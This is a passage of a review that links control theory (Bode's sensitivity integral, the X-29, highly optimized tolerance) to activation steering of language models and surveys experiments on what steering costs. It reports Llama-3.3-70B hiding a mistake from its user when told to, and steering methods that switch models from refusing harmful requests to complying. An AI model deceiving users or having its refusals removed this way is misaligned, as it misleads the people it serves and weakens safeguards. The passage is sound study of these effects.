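An input planned in advance leaves the link weights of a linear system unchanged, so the stability margin stays the same too. Feedback is different because the controller measures the system and sets the input accordingly. In the one-variable system with a = 0.99, a controller could always apply −0.49x plus a new command v. The system then behaves as

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + v(t)

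Control makes this system more robust, raising its margin from 0.01 to 0.5. It also makes the system harder for the next user to move, because the minimum command energy needed to reach 1 rises from 0.02 to 0.75.

Engineers often use feedback to make good systems from bad components, a benefit listed in LTH's *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020), a set of lecture slides. For example, an amplifier with a gain of 10,000 that feeds back 1% of its output has an overall gain of 10,000/(1 + 100), or 99. If ageing halves the amplifier's own gain, the overall gain falls only to 98. The slides also list two drawbacks: feedback can cause instability, and it carries measurement noise into the system.

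A theorem from Hendrik Bode's work on amplifiers in the 1940s limits how much feedback can do. For a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω, the sensitivity S(ω) is the size of the remaining error with feedback divided by its size without. A value of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90% of the error, and a value above 1 means that it makes the error larger. Bode's integral is

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the unstable growth rates)

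with the integral running over all frequencies from zero upwards. If the system and controller have no unstable part, the right-hand side is zero. Any reduction of errors at some frequencies then requires an equal area of amplification at others. The theorem applies to linear systems with fixed rules, one input and one output, once the controller has made the whole loop stable. The loop's response must also fall off fast enough at high frequencies. Control theorists have extended the theorem to delays and to several inputs and outputs.

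Suppose an engineer wants to cut a stable system's errors to a tenth at all frequencies up to 10 radians per second. The area below zero is 10 × ln(0.1), or about −23. If the balancing amplification is spread evenly over the next 40 radians per second, its logarithm must be 23/40, or 0.58, so errors there grow by a factor of 1.8. The factor would be 10 if the amplification were spread over only 10 radians per second, and 1.06 if it were spread over 400, so the penalty seems easy to avoid with a wide enough band.

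In *Respect the Unstable*, based on a 1989 lecture, the control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) explained why amplification usually can't be spread thinly over a very wide range of frequencies. The equipment would have to respond in a precise, known way across the whole range, and real equipment does so only up to a limit, which he called the available bandwidth. Beyond it, motors lag, structures bend and the engineer's model is no longer accurate, so nearly all the amplification has to fit below that limit. Stein compared the control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can choose where to pile the dirt but cannot get rid of it.

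### Aircraft made unstable on purpose

Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. A conventional stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards to balance the lift of the wings, which wastes lift and adds weight. Making the aircraft less stable can reduce this waste and make it more manoeuvrable and quicker to respond. Because the X-29's designers wanted slight instability at supersonic speeds, the aircraft was highly unstable at lower speeds. Small deviations in pitch could grow at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. Stein likened flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

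For a simplified shape of the sensitivity curve, Bode's integral gives the lowest possible peak amplification:

M = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ]

For the X-29, the growth rate p was 6, the frequency Ω₁ up to which the aircraft had to perform well was 3 radians per second, and Stein put the available bandwidth Ωₐ at 40 radians per second. These values give a peak amplification of about 1.7. With no instability (p = 0), the same formula gives 1.08, so nearly all of the amplification comes from the choice to make the aircraft unstable. Phase margin measures how much extra delay the loop can take before it becomes unstable. Military rules required a margin of 45 degrees, but Stein's idealised design reached only 35. Several teams looked for a controller that met the rules and found none, so the X-29 flew under a special exemption.

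Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked this analysis for NASA against six detailed models of the aircraft. The integral held in a numerical check, and 40 was a reasonable figure for the available bandwidth. Stein had attributed the limit to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the computers, but Grauer traced it mainly to the motors that move the control surfaces and their interaction with the controller. Part of the controller had raised the available bandwidth from about 25 to 40, so better design can move the limit, which Stein had claimed was purely a property of the hardware.

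Grauer also applied the method to the X-59, a supersonic aircraft about half as unstable as the X-29. The robustness estimated from the hardware alone was higher than in the detailed models, although the gain and phase margins in those models were still acceptable. He concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set exact limits. The theorem proves that there is a trade-off, but engineers still need a detailed model to find out how large it is.

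Unstable aircraft have two further weaknesses. They depend completely on the controller, since a pilot cannot take over for long if it fails. They are also stable only within a certain range, because a control surface can move only so far and so fast. A one-variable example shows the effect:

x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t), with u between −1 and 1

From x = 9, the strongest correction brings the system to 8.9 and it recovers, but from x = 11 even the strongest correction leaves it at 11.1 and it never recovers. Tests with small disturbances would not reveal this boundary. Stein cited the 1989 crash of a prototype Saab Gripen as a likely real case, based on media reports that attributed the crash to how the control software behaved once the control surfaces had reached their maximum speed.

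Doyle's *Universal laws and architecture 3* applies the same kind of reasoning outside engineering. It treats a related integral as a universal law and uses it to explain oscillations in sugar metabolism.

### Systems tuned to expected disturbances

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle described another way design can produce fragility, which they called highly optimized tolerance. In their best-known model, a forester arranges trees and firebreaks to get the most timber, given where sparks usually land. The best layouts lose little timber to the usual fires but can lose a great deal when sparks land somewhere unexpected or a firebreak has a flaw.

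In an invented example of this mechanism, a forester has 100 units of firebreak to divide between two regions, and a fire in a region with b units destroys 1,000/b trees. In past records, 99% of fires started in region A. The average loss is lowest when each region's share is proportional to the square root of its probability of fire, which gives A about 91 units and B about 9.

| Plan | Loss per fire in A | Loss per fire in B | Average if 99% start in A | Average if 99% start in B |
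|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to past fires | 11 | 109 | 12 | 109 |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Equal shares, twice the budget | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The tuned plan cuts the average loss by 40% compared with equal shares, as long as fires keep starting where they used to. If more than about 9% of them start in B, equal shares do better. The plan is fragile because it uses past records well, not because of a planning mistake.

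In the same example, a forester with twice the budget can escape the trade-off and do better than the tuned plan in both regions. Highly optimized tolerance therefore depends on scarce resources and on a narrow set of expected conditions. It describes how optimised systems can become fragile, but does not imply that they all do.

### Applying these results to neural networks

None of these theorems covers a large language model. The result from Pasqualetti and colleagues applies only to linear networks and to nonlinear networks near an equilibrium, and in 2020 they described a theory for fully nonlinear networks as ongoing research. A linear network can approximate a neural network close to a particular input, but each input has its own approximation. Strong steering may well push the activations outside the region where the approximation holds.

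In a linear system, a fixed steering vector would be an ordinary input and leave the margin unchanged. In a nonlinear network, steering can also change how strongly a unit responds to other inputs. For example, some networks use the S-shaped function tanh, which has a slope of 1 at zero but only 0.07 at 2. If steering moves the input of a tanh unit from 0 to 2, the weights stay the same, but the unit responds about 14 times less to small changes in its input. This could protect the output from noise, but it could also stop the model from using new information in its prompt. Steering another unit from 2 back to 0 would have the opposite effect. The mathematics therefore gives no general reason to expect steering to make a network either more or less fragile.

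The trade-offs also fit neural networks poorly. Activation steering usually adds a number to every activation in a layer, so a shortage of leaders is not the problem. Bode's integral applies to controllers that measure and correct, which a fixed vector does not do. It might apply approximately to a method that monitors a model's output and adjusts the steering strength in response. The stability margin assumes a process that can continue indefinitely, whereas a language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. The model does form a loop across tokens by reading its own earlier output, but each step ends with picking one token from a discrete set, which linear theory doesn't describe.

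Highly optimized tolerance depends least on linearity and most closely resembles fine-tuning. A developer who trains a model on a narrow set of examples is in a similar position to the forester with past records. The comparison predicts a loss under new conditions only if the model's capacity is scarce, or if training unnecessarily takes capacity away from other tasks. A very large network may have capacity to spare, like the forester with twice the budget.

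Researchers could also test whether a similar trade-off between energy and margin holds for neural networks. If it does, models that need less steering strength for a given change in behaviour should tolerate less random change to their weights. Even a clear relation between the two across many models would only show that easily steered models tend to be fragile, not that steering a model makes it fragile.

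## Experiments on what activation steering costs

No theorem determines how steering affects a language model, so researchers have to measure it. In their experiments, stronger steering usually harms the model's abilities more, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the steering method and on which abilities they test.

### Building a steering vector

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used contrastive activation addition, a common form of the averaging method described earlier. It starts from pairs of texts that contain the same question but opposite answers. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, one text ends with an answer that agrees with the user's opinion and the other with an answer that does not. With activations h recorded at the position of the answer in each of N pairs, the steering vector is the average difference:

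v = (1/N) × Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Subtracting removes most of the question's effect, since both texts contain the question. Averaging across pairs removes many effects of incidental wording. Raj built each vector from 204 to 900 pairs, depending on the behaviour.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which differ by (2, 0) in one pair of texts and (2, 2) in another. The average difference is v = (2, 1), so steering at strength 0.5 raises the first activation by 1 and the second by 0.5. If the model also uses the second activation for arithmetic, steering will disturb its arithmetic too. Side effects like this are hard to avoid because the vector includes everything that differed on average between the two sets of texts.

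The same vector can be a hard push in one layer and a gentle one in another, because activations tend to grow from layer to layer. Raj therefore also reported a relative strength:

relative strength = |m| × (length of v) / (typical length of h)

A push of length 5 is 10% of an activation of length 50, but half of an activation of length 10. The choice of layer also matters. Raj tried every layer and found that steering worked best 35% to 52% of the way through three of the four models, and 63% to 70% of the way through the fourth.

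A large enough push in any direction will change a model's output, so Raj compared the real vectors with random vectors of the same length, vectors built from pairs with shuffled labels, and random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated prompts about as much as the real ones did. These controls had almost no average effect on the target behaviour, while the real vectors moved the probability of the target answer by 12 percentage points in the intended direction. The effect of steering therefore depends on the vector's direction and does not come merely from disrupting the model.

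Other methods train the vector on examples of the wanted behaviour, or vary its strength from token to token.

### Steering compared with prompting

The broadest comparison comes from SteerScope, a test suite by Yang and colleagues. They applied 23 methods to two instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with 2 billion (2B) and 9 billion (9B) weights. Nineteen of the methods were forms of activation steering, and the others were two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers. The researchers tested 500 concepts, but only 20 for full fine-tuning because it took so much computation. For each concept, another language model wrote a short instruction for the main prompting method and 72 pairs of answers, each pair having one answer with the concept and one without.

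They combined their eleven tests of side effects, including relevance to the question and social bias, by expressing each loss as a share of the test's range and averaging the results. The tests covered safety because steering towards one trait can also change how often a model refuses requests or shows bias, and how often attacks on it succeed.

On both models, any steering method that had a stronger effect than the written prompts also had larger side effects. A-PSR, which learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the steering strength for each token, raised the concept score by 1.2 points on the 2B model and 1.3 on the 9B model, on a scale from 0 to 2. It also worsened scores on the eleven tests by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges, respectively. For most methods with an adjustable strength, side effects grew along with the intended effect. Vectors made by simple averaging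 generally gave a worse trade-off than trained ones.

Weighting all eleven tests equally hardly affected this result. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and on each model, with more than 99.8% of those sets, no other method dominated the written prompts. The figure fell to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model when most of the weight went to a few tests. A user who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

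Prompting may not always be the better choice. A-PSR had a stronger effect than the written prompts, so a user who wants that effect may accept its greater drawbacks. Most steering methods also offered 14 strengths to choose from, while prompting was a single point on the graph. Yang and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, FaithSteer-BENCH, tested each method at only one calibrated setting.

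Some weak interventions improved scores, including the 2B model's results on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of steering, these gains disappeared or turned into losses. The gains therefore depended on the concept, and would not have come from just any slight disturbance.

The language model GPT-4o-mini scored concept expression, relevance and fluency. In an earlier check of the same scoring method, its ratings correlated at 0.58 with those of five people, whose ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other. It was therefore about as reliable as a human rater, which is not very reliable for any single answer. Averaging over thousands of answers reduces random error but not any bias the model has towards certain styles. The knowledge and mathematics tests avoid this problem because they have fixed correct answers.

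### What prompting costs

Prompting also has a trade-off between effect and relevance. On English prompts for 50 of the concepts, the written instructions lowered relevance by 0.11 points out of 2 on the 2B model and by 0.04 on the 9B model. Yang and colleagues also tried a fixed instruction to include the concept even where it made no sense. This lowered relevance by 0.30 on the 2B model and 0.51 on the 9B model. On the 9B model, it also had the strongest effect of any method, a gain of 1.45 points.

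Part of this loss comes from the task itself. An answer about tax law becomes less relevant when it mentions volcanoes, even if the instruction asked for that. The example answers for the steering methods had the same problem, because their writer was told to include the concept even if it made the answer less coherent. The comparison between methods is still informative, since all were tested on the same kind of request, but the losses would probably be smaller for a behaviour that suits most questions, such as a formal tone.

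A prompt is also less useful when someone else controls the instructions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a role in which it had made a mistake and told it to hide the mistake from the user. The model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty, compared with 93 when it was told to report truthfully. Steering both the prompt and the answer with a fixed honesty vector raised the score to 75 despite the dishonest instruction, and lowered coherence from 94 to 89. Steering only the answer raised honesty to just 38.

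### Prompts in other languages

Yang and colleagues also tested how well each method carried over from English to four other languages. They report a retention ratio, where 1 means that the whole improvement carried over. They calculate it from the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency. This mean is sensitive to low scores, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

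| Method | Concept gain on 2B, English → other languages | Relevance loss on 2B, English → other languages | Retention, 2B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| DiffMean (simple averaging) | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

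The intended effect mostly carried over to the other languages, but the side effects were larger. On the 2B model, relevance fell more than in English for 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English to include, and fluency fell more for 9. On the 9B model, relevance fell more for 14 of 15 methods. These counts include prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the problem is not specific to steering.

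On the 2B model, DiffMean's vector increased concept expression as much in the other languages as in English, but the loss of relevance more than doubled and the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. Measuring only concept expression would have made the method look fully robust to the change of language.

DiffMean did much better on the 9B model than on the 2B model, which may be due to the choice of layer rather than model size. Yang and colleagues steered both models at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% of the way through the 9B model. Raj's best layers were all in the first 70% of the network, so layer 20 may have been too late in the 2B model. A-PSR and LoRA, which act on several layers, retained about as much on one model as on the other, which fits this explanation.

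The figures for full fine-tuning are less certain than the others because they cover only 13 concepts on the 2B model and 15 on the 9B model, compared with 50 for the other methods. For methods with an adjustable strength, Yang and colleagues chose the strength using the English test prompts, which could make the English results look slightly too good and retention slightly too low.

### Steering within a fixed budget

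Raj asked how much a model can be steered if it may lose only a little of its ability. Raj steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination (making up facts), both up and down in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, giving 56 cases. In each case, Raj chose the layer where steering had the largest effect, then the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss of ability within a limit. The limit was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, science and common sense. The lower end of the confidence interval had to stay within the limit, not just the measured score.

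Raj then held the settings constant and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if it still clearly affected the behaviour and stayed within the budget on all three tests.

| Budget | Cases with a usable strength | Effect held | Abilities held | Both held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | not reported | not reported | 43 (76.8%) |

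The percentages exclude cases where not steering was the best choice. As a share of all 56 cases, survival was 16%, 71% and 77%. With the strictest budget, steering was therefore rarely both useful and safe for the protected abilities.

Steering's intended effect on behaviour was much more predictable than its side effects. The average shift was 12.5 percentage points on the questions used to choose the settings and 12.4 on new ones. This suggests that choosing a steering strength on test data, as Yang and colleagues did, need not exaggerate the intended effect by much. By contrast, all 24 settings at the 1-point budget had looked acceptable during selection, but 15 failed the ability tests on new questions.

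Some of those failures may reflect the strictness of the test rather than real damage. Suppose steering corrects 50 of 1,500 answers and makes 50 others wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change still extends more than 1 point below zero, so the setting fails. Raj acknowledges this problem, which matters much less at 3 and 5 points.

The results might also understate what careful steering can achieve. Raj chose each layer only for its effect on the target behaviour, without considering side effects, so another layer might have offered a better trade-off. In a further experiment, Raj steered one behaviour at a relative strength of 0.20 and measured the change in the other six. The average change was largest about 42% of the way through the network, at 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths tested. Many of the layers Raj chose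 for the main experiment were at that depth. The layers where steering works best may therefore also be where it most affects other behaviours.

### Abilities outside the budget

A budget limits losses only in the abilities it covers. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two abilities that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose by 6.6% on ordinary encyclopedia text. Both losses tended to be greater at higher relative strengths.

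Each case was tested on the same 64 mathematics problems, so one problem was worth 1.6 points and the individual results are uncertain. Only 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear drop. The average loss is more reliable, and it is more than three times the loss the budget allowed on the protected tests. One plausible reason is that a multiple-choice test needs only one decision, while a written solution needs hundreds of steered tokens, any of which can introduce an error. Raj also cites Sprejer and colleagues (2026) as evidence that steering can lower task accuracy and output quality.

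The steered behaviour did not always carry over to new material either. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. The vectors moved answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but the effect was statistically clear in only 9. In the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, a median of 46.5% of that effect remained on the new subject. Hallucination vectors carried over better to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with a clear effect in 7 of 8 cases.

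All of these effects appeared when the models chose between two given answers, and the results were more mixed when they wrote freely. Raj tested free writing with 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
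| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination seems to have made the models hallucinate slightly more, although Raj did not check the judge's ratings against human ratings.

Llama 3.1 failed to finish its answer within 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj removed these prompts before the judge rated the answers, so the ratings exclude the most obvious failures.

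### Methods that do less damage

Not every experiment found large costs. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotated activations instead of adding a vector to them. Many models rescale their activations before each processing step, which makes direction more important than length. Vu and Nguyen chose a plane with two perpendicular axes, b₁ and b₂, where b₁ is the direction associated with the behaviour. If p is the part of h that lies in this plane, steering to an angle θ gives

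new h = h − p + |p| × (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

For example, if p is (3, 4), steering it to an angle of zero changes it to (5, 0). Its length is still 5, and nothing outside the plane changes.

They applied this method to refusal in six models with 3 to 14 billion weights, testing every 10 degrees around the full circle. As the angle changed, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back again. Scores on six ability tests mostly stayed close to those of the unsteered models, and sometimes exceeded them. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores dropped at angles from 160 to 280 degrees. Each test had only 100 questions, so a drop of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed, and a drop that size would matter under Raj's budgets.

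These results come from an adaptive version that rotates only activations pointing towards refusal. When Vu and Nguyen rotated all activations, the models with 7 billion weights or more still wrote coherent text, but the two smallest often did not. One of them answered English prompts with scattered phrases of refusal in several languages.

Herbster and colleagues also steered selectively. They measured how far each activation points in the honest direction, a number p, and set a threshold t between typical honest and dishonest values. Their mirror method leaves an activation alone if p is above t, and otherwise moves it by

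2m × (t − p)

in the honest direction. With a strength of 1 and a threshold of 0, it moves an activation at −3 to +3 and one at −0.1 to +0.1, while one at +2 stays where it is. A related method, which they call steering to a target, moves every activation below the threshold to the same value.

At the selected settings, adding a fixed vector lowered Llama-3.3-70B's scores on all three ability tests, which were MMLU and two tests of open-ended answers. The mirror method preserved these abilities best, but it had a weaker effect on honesty, raising it to 62, compared with 75 for the fixed vector. This comparison alone doesn't show that the mirror method has a better trade-off, because a weaker fixed vector would also have done less damage.

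The results for the target method are stronger evidence that the damage from steering depends on how one steers. This method raised honesty to 77, slightly higher than the fixed vector did, and damaged the model's abilities less. Coherence was 87 compared with 89, a difference within the margin of error. When Herbster and colleagues steered towards compassion in ten-turn conversations, coherence declined with the fixed vector but not with either selective method. The fixed vector also caused the most repetition.

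The selective methods also worked after fine-tuning changed the model's weights. Herbster and colleagues used the vector from the original Llama-3.3-70B to steer a copy that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. On a separate honesty test, the copy's score rose from 46% to 79% with the target method and 75% with the mirror method. The original model scored 56% without steering.

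The selective methods probably do well on ability tests partly because they leave most of the questions alone. The adaptive version of Angular Steering should rarely act on questions about science or history, because the activations for harmless requests tend to point away from refusal. Herbster and colleagues found one clear loss with the target method, and it fits this explanation. On Llama, ordinary questions often fell near or below the honesty threshold, so the method steered them too, and the model's abilities suffered. Leaving ordinary questions alone is good for users, but it means that we learn little from these tests about how well the model reasons while the method is changing its activations. A better test would use difficult problems on which the method has to intervene.

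It is unclear whether steering harms larger models less. The smallest models in Vu and Nguyen's experiment were the most fragile, but A-PSR's side effects were about as large on Yang and colleagues' 9B model as on their 2B model, and a fixed vector still damaged a 70B model. All of these experiments used open models because steering requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for commercial models offered only through an online service.

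## Experiments on why steered models degrade or recover

There are two leading explanations for how models respond to steering. One is that strong steering does damage by pushing activations outside the range that later layers learned to process. The other is that later layers partly undo disturbances, which would explain why models often tolerate weak steering. The two are compatible and may describe the same process at different steering strengths, but nobody has yet tested them together directly.

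### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues, whose single formula covers steering, LoRA and fine-tuning, measure the wanted effect of an intervention as preference and its damage as lost utility. If A₊ is the answer that expresses the target concept, A₋ is the matching answer that expresses its opposite, and P is the probability that the model gives to an answer, then

preference log-odds = ln[P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

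utility log-odds = ln[(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

Suppose the prompt is a request for a restaurant review and the target is a positive tone. The probabilities in this example are made up, and are much higher than those of real full-length answers.

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable review | 3% | 4.5% |
| Unfavourable review | 7% | 0.5% |
| Preference odds | 3:7 | 9:1 |
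| Preference log-odds | −0.85 | 2.20 |
| Utility | 10% | 5% |
| Utility log-odds | −2.20 | −2.94 |

The odds of the favourable review over the unfavourable one rise 21-fold, mostly because the unfavourable review becomes rare. The favourable review becomes only 1.5 times as likely, and half of the pair's original 10% probability goes to other replies.

This method assumes that preference and utility are independent, so that the probability of an answer is their product. Before steering, the favourable review's probability of 3% is 10% × 30%. The assumption can fail, for example if steering makes only favourable reviews clumsy. Their probability then falls, and the method records a weaker preference even though the damage is to quality. The assumption is especially doubtful for behaviours such as refusal, which determine whether the model does the task. The utility measure has a separate problem,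 because the replies outside the pair may include other good reviews.

### How the effects change with strength

Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA and fine-tuning of part of one layer in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and found similarly shaped curves for all three. Preference log-odds rose almost linearly at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero strength, stayed close to its maximum over a narrow range, then fell and eventually levelled off. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another steering method, in which the intended effect levelled off while perplexity and repetition rose sharply.

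Xu and colleagues explain these curves by assuming that normal activations lie on or near a manifold, a thin and possibly curved region within the much larger space of possible activations. The later layers have learned to process activations from this region, so their output becomes less reliable the further steering moves an activation away from it. They represent this reliability by a validity factor between 0 and 1:

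D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is closest to the manifold, while L and p set how quickly validity falls on either side. The predicted curves are

preference log-odds = (αm + β) × D(m) + b

utility log-odds = β′ × D(m) + b′

Steering therefore affects preference both directly, through αm, and by reducing validity, but it affects utility only by reducing validity. With m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = ½, α = 1 and β = b = 0, the values are:

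| Strength m | Validity D | Preference log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.94 |

Going from a strength of 4 to 8 adds little preference but nearly halves validity.

The formulas accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the measured curves in most cases. This is weaker evidence for the manifold than it seems, because the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, including separate values of m₀, L and p for positive and negative strengths, and can fit many smooth curves. The fit was also made without measuring how far activations are from normal ones.

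A harder test was to fit the curves on one set of questions and use them to predict results on another. This mostly worked for steering vectors. But for fine-tuning, the preference curves predicted worse than a flat line at the average on ten concepts from the AxBench test suite. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the effect of a weight change depends on the input. Each concept also had only eight test questions, so some of the failure may be noise.

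This analysis led to a training method called SPLIT. Its loss rewards the model for keeping both answers likely, which protects utility, and penalizes it until the preference log-odds reach a set margin. On the AxBench concepts, SPLIT produced the strongest concept expression in all six combinations of model and intervention type. It had the best combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency in four of the six. The largest gain was for LoRA on Qwen, where SPLIT scored 1.64 out of 2 and the next best method scored 1.40. Training for utility can therefore reverse some of the degradation, but not consistently.

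### Returning activations to their normal range

If steered models degrade because their activations leave the manifold, moving those activations back towards it should repair some of the damage. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. They trained it on one billion activations from a Llama model. After steering an activation, they mixed it half and half with noise and had the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The result was closer to a normal activation but kept much of the steering.

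With this correction, an 8B Llama model expressed the concept more strongly at the same fluency, both for 500 randomly chosen directions and for three personality traits. When the model was steered towards an "evil" personality, for example, its fluency was 34 out of 100 at a steering strength of 2 without the correction and at a strength of 3 with it. On a smaller model, diffusion models that had learned the distribution of activations better also gave better results.

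This is the best evidence that abnormal activations cause some of the damage, because Luo and colleagues changed the activations and observed the effect on the text. It doesn't show that they cause all of it. A fluency of 34 is still poor, so the correction only reduced the trade-off. In the experiments on the smaller model, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation, which is very strong steering. Applying the correction to unsteered activations made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

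The path that steering takes may also matter. Suppose normal activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and steering should move one halfway from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A straight line leads to (0.5, 0.5), inside the circle, while following the circle leads to (0.71, 0.71), which is on it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared these two approaches in a language model whose activations formed a curve as the target distribution changed. Straight-line steering pushed the model's predictions far from the target distribution, while steering along the curve kept them much closer.

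### Layers that undo disturbances

Each layer of a language model adds its own contribution to the activations it receives. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that a layer often partly cancels the contribution of the layer before it. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, averaged about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

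They suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs such large vectors. However, the correction cancels some directions and reinforces others, so it need not weaken every steering vector. They found the correction in five of seven model families, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. In published checkpoints of the OLMo models, it appeared during pretraining, so it is not a product of post-training.

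Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, disturbed activations at an early layer and measured the change near the end of the network. Small disturbances had almost no effect, a pattern known as an activation plateau. They then compared pushes along one concept, such as gender or wealth, with pushes split between two concepts. Their measurements fit a rule in which an evenly split push must be larger by a factor of

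2^(1/2 − 1/p)

to break out of the plateau. For random directions p was about 2, so splitting the push made no difference. For concept directions p was typically about 2.3, so the split push had to be about 5% larger.

This difference is small, but it appeared in all six models they tested, and it suggests that the models correct meaningful directions less than mixtures of them. In a small artificial network where they knew the true directions, p was 3 to 3.4 with those directions and about 2.3 to 2.6 with slightly wrong ones. The real effect in language models may therefore be larger than the measured one.

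### Basins around natural activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, offer a more detailed account. A basin is a region in which the layers draw nearby activations together. To map basins, they took an activation x and a perpendicular direction u of length 1, and traced a circle through x:

γ(θ) = |x| × (cos θ · x/|x| + sin θ · u)

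Rotating the activation x = (5, 0) by 90 degrees toward the direction u = (0, 1) gives (0, 5). The researchers passed every point on the circle traced by this rotation through one or more layers and measured how quickly the output changed with the angle. Slow change means that the layers squeeze nearby activations together, as in a basin, while fast change marks a barrier between basins.

They used circles because steering along straight lines made activations extremely long. In models that rescale activations before each processing step, such long activations cause the layers to add nearly the same thing whatever the input. This suggests a simpler reason why Xu and colleagues' curves level off. When the steering term m·v is much longer than the original activation h, rescaling leaves little of the information in h, so the model's output depends less and less on the question.

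Finlayson and colleagues compared natural activations, from real text, with artificial ones that had similar statistics. Pairs of natural activations usually had a barrier between them, while artificial pairs tended to share one basin. Given one pair of each kind, the height of the barrier alone was enough to identify the natural pair 94% to more than 99% of the time, depending on the model and the type of artificial activation. Artificial activations also behaved more like natural ones after passing through more layers, which is what error correction would produce. Some of these experiments removed all earlier text except a start marker to isolate the layers' own effect, so they do not fully represent normal use.

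On this account, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, answers to a harmless question and refusals of a harmful one occupied different basins along the refusal direction. When the researchers steered only the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused, and later tokens mostly stayed in that basin without further steering. The refusal text may have kept them there, since the model generates each new token based on the text so far.

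### Choosing the strength for each input

Finlayson and colleagues also found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek. Moving an English activation across the barrier towards Chinese made the model's next token Chinese. If basins control the output, the best steering strength should differ between inputs, because some activations start further from the barrier than others.

As a simplified example, suppose the English basin has its centre at 0, the Chinese basin has its centre at 1, and each layer halves an activation's distance from the nearest centre. A fixed push of 0.6 moves an activation from 0.1 to 0.7, and the next two layers take it to 0.85 and 0.93. The same push moves another activation from −0.2 to 0.4, and the layers take it back to 0.2 and 0.1, so the steering fails. A push of 0.9 would take the first activation exactly to 1, and the second would need a push of 1.2.

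Finlayson and colleagues' adaptive method similarly finds the slowest point of the neighbouring basin for each activation and sets the steering strength to reach it. They compared this method with a fixed strength, tuned on Wikipedia text, for steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese.

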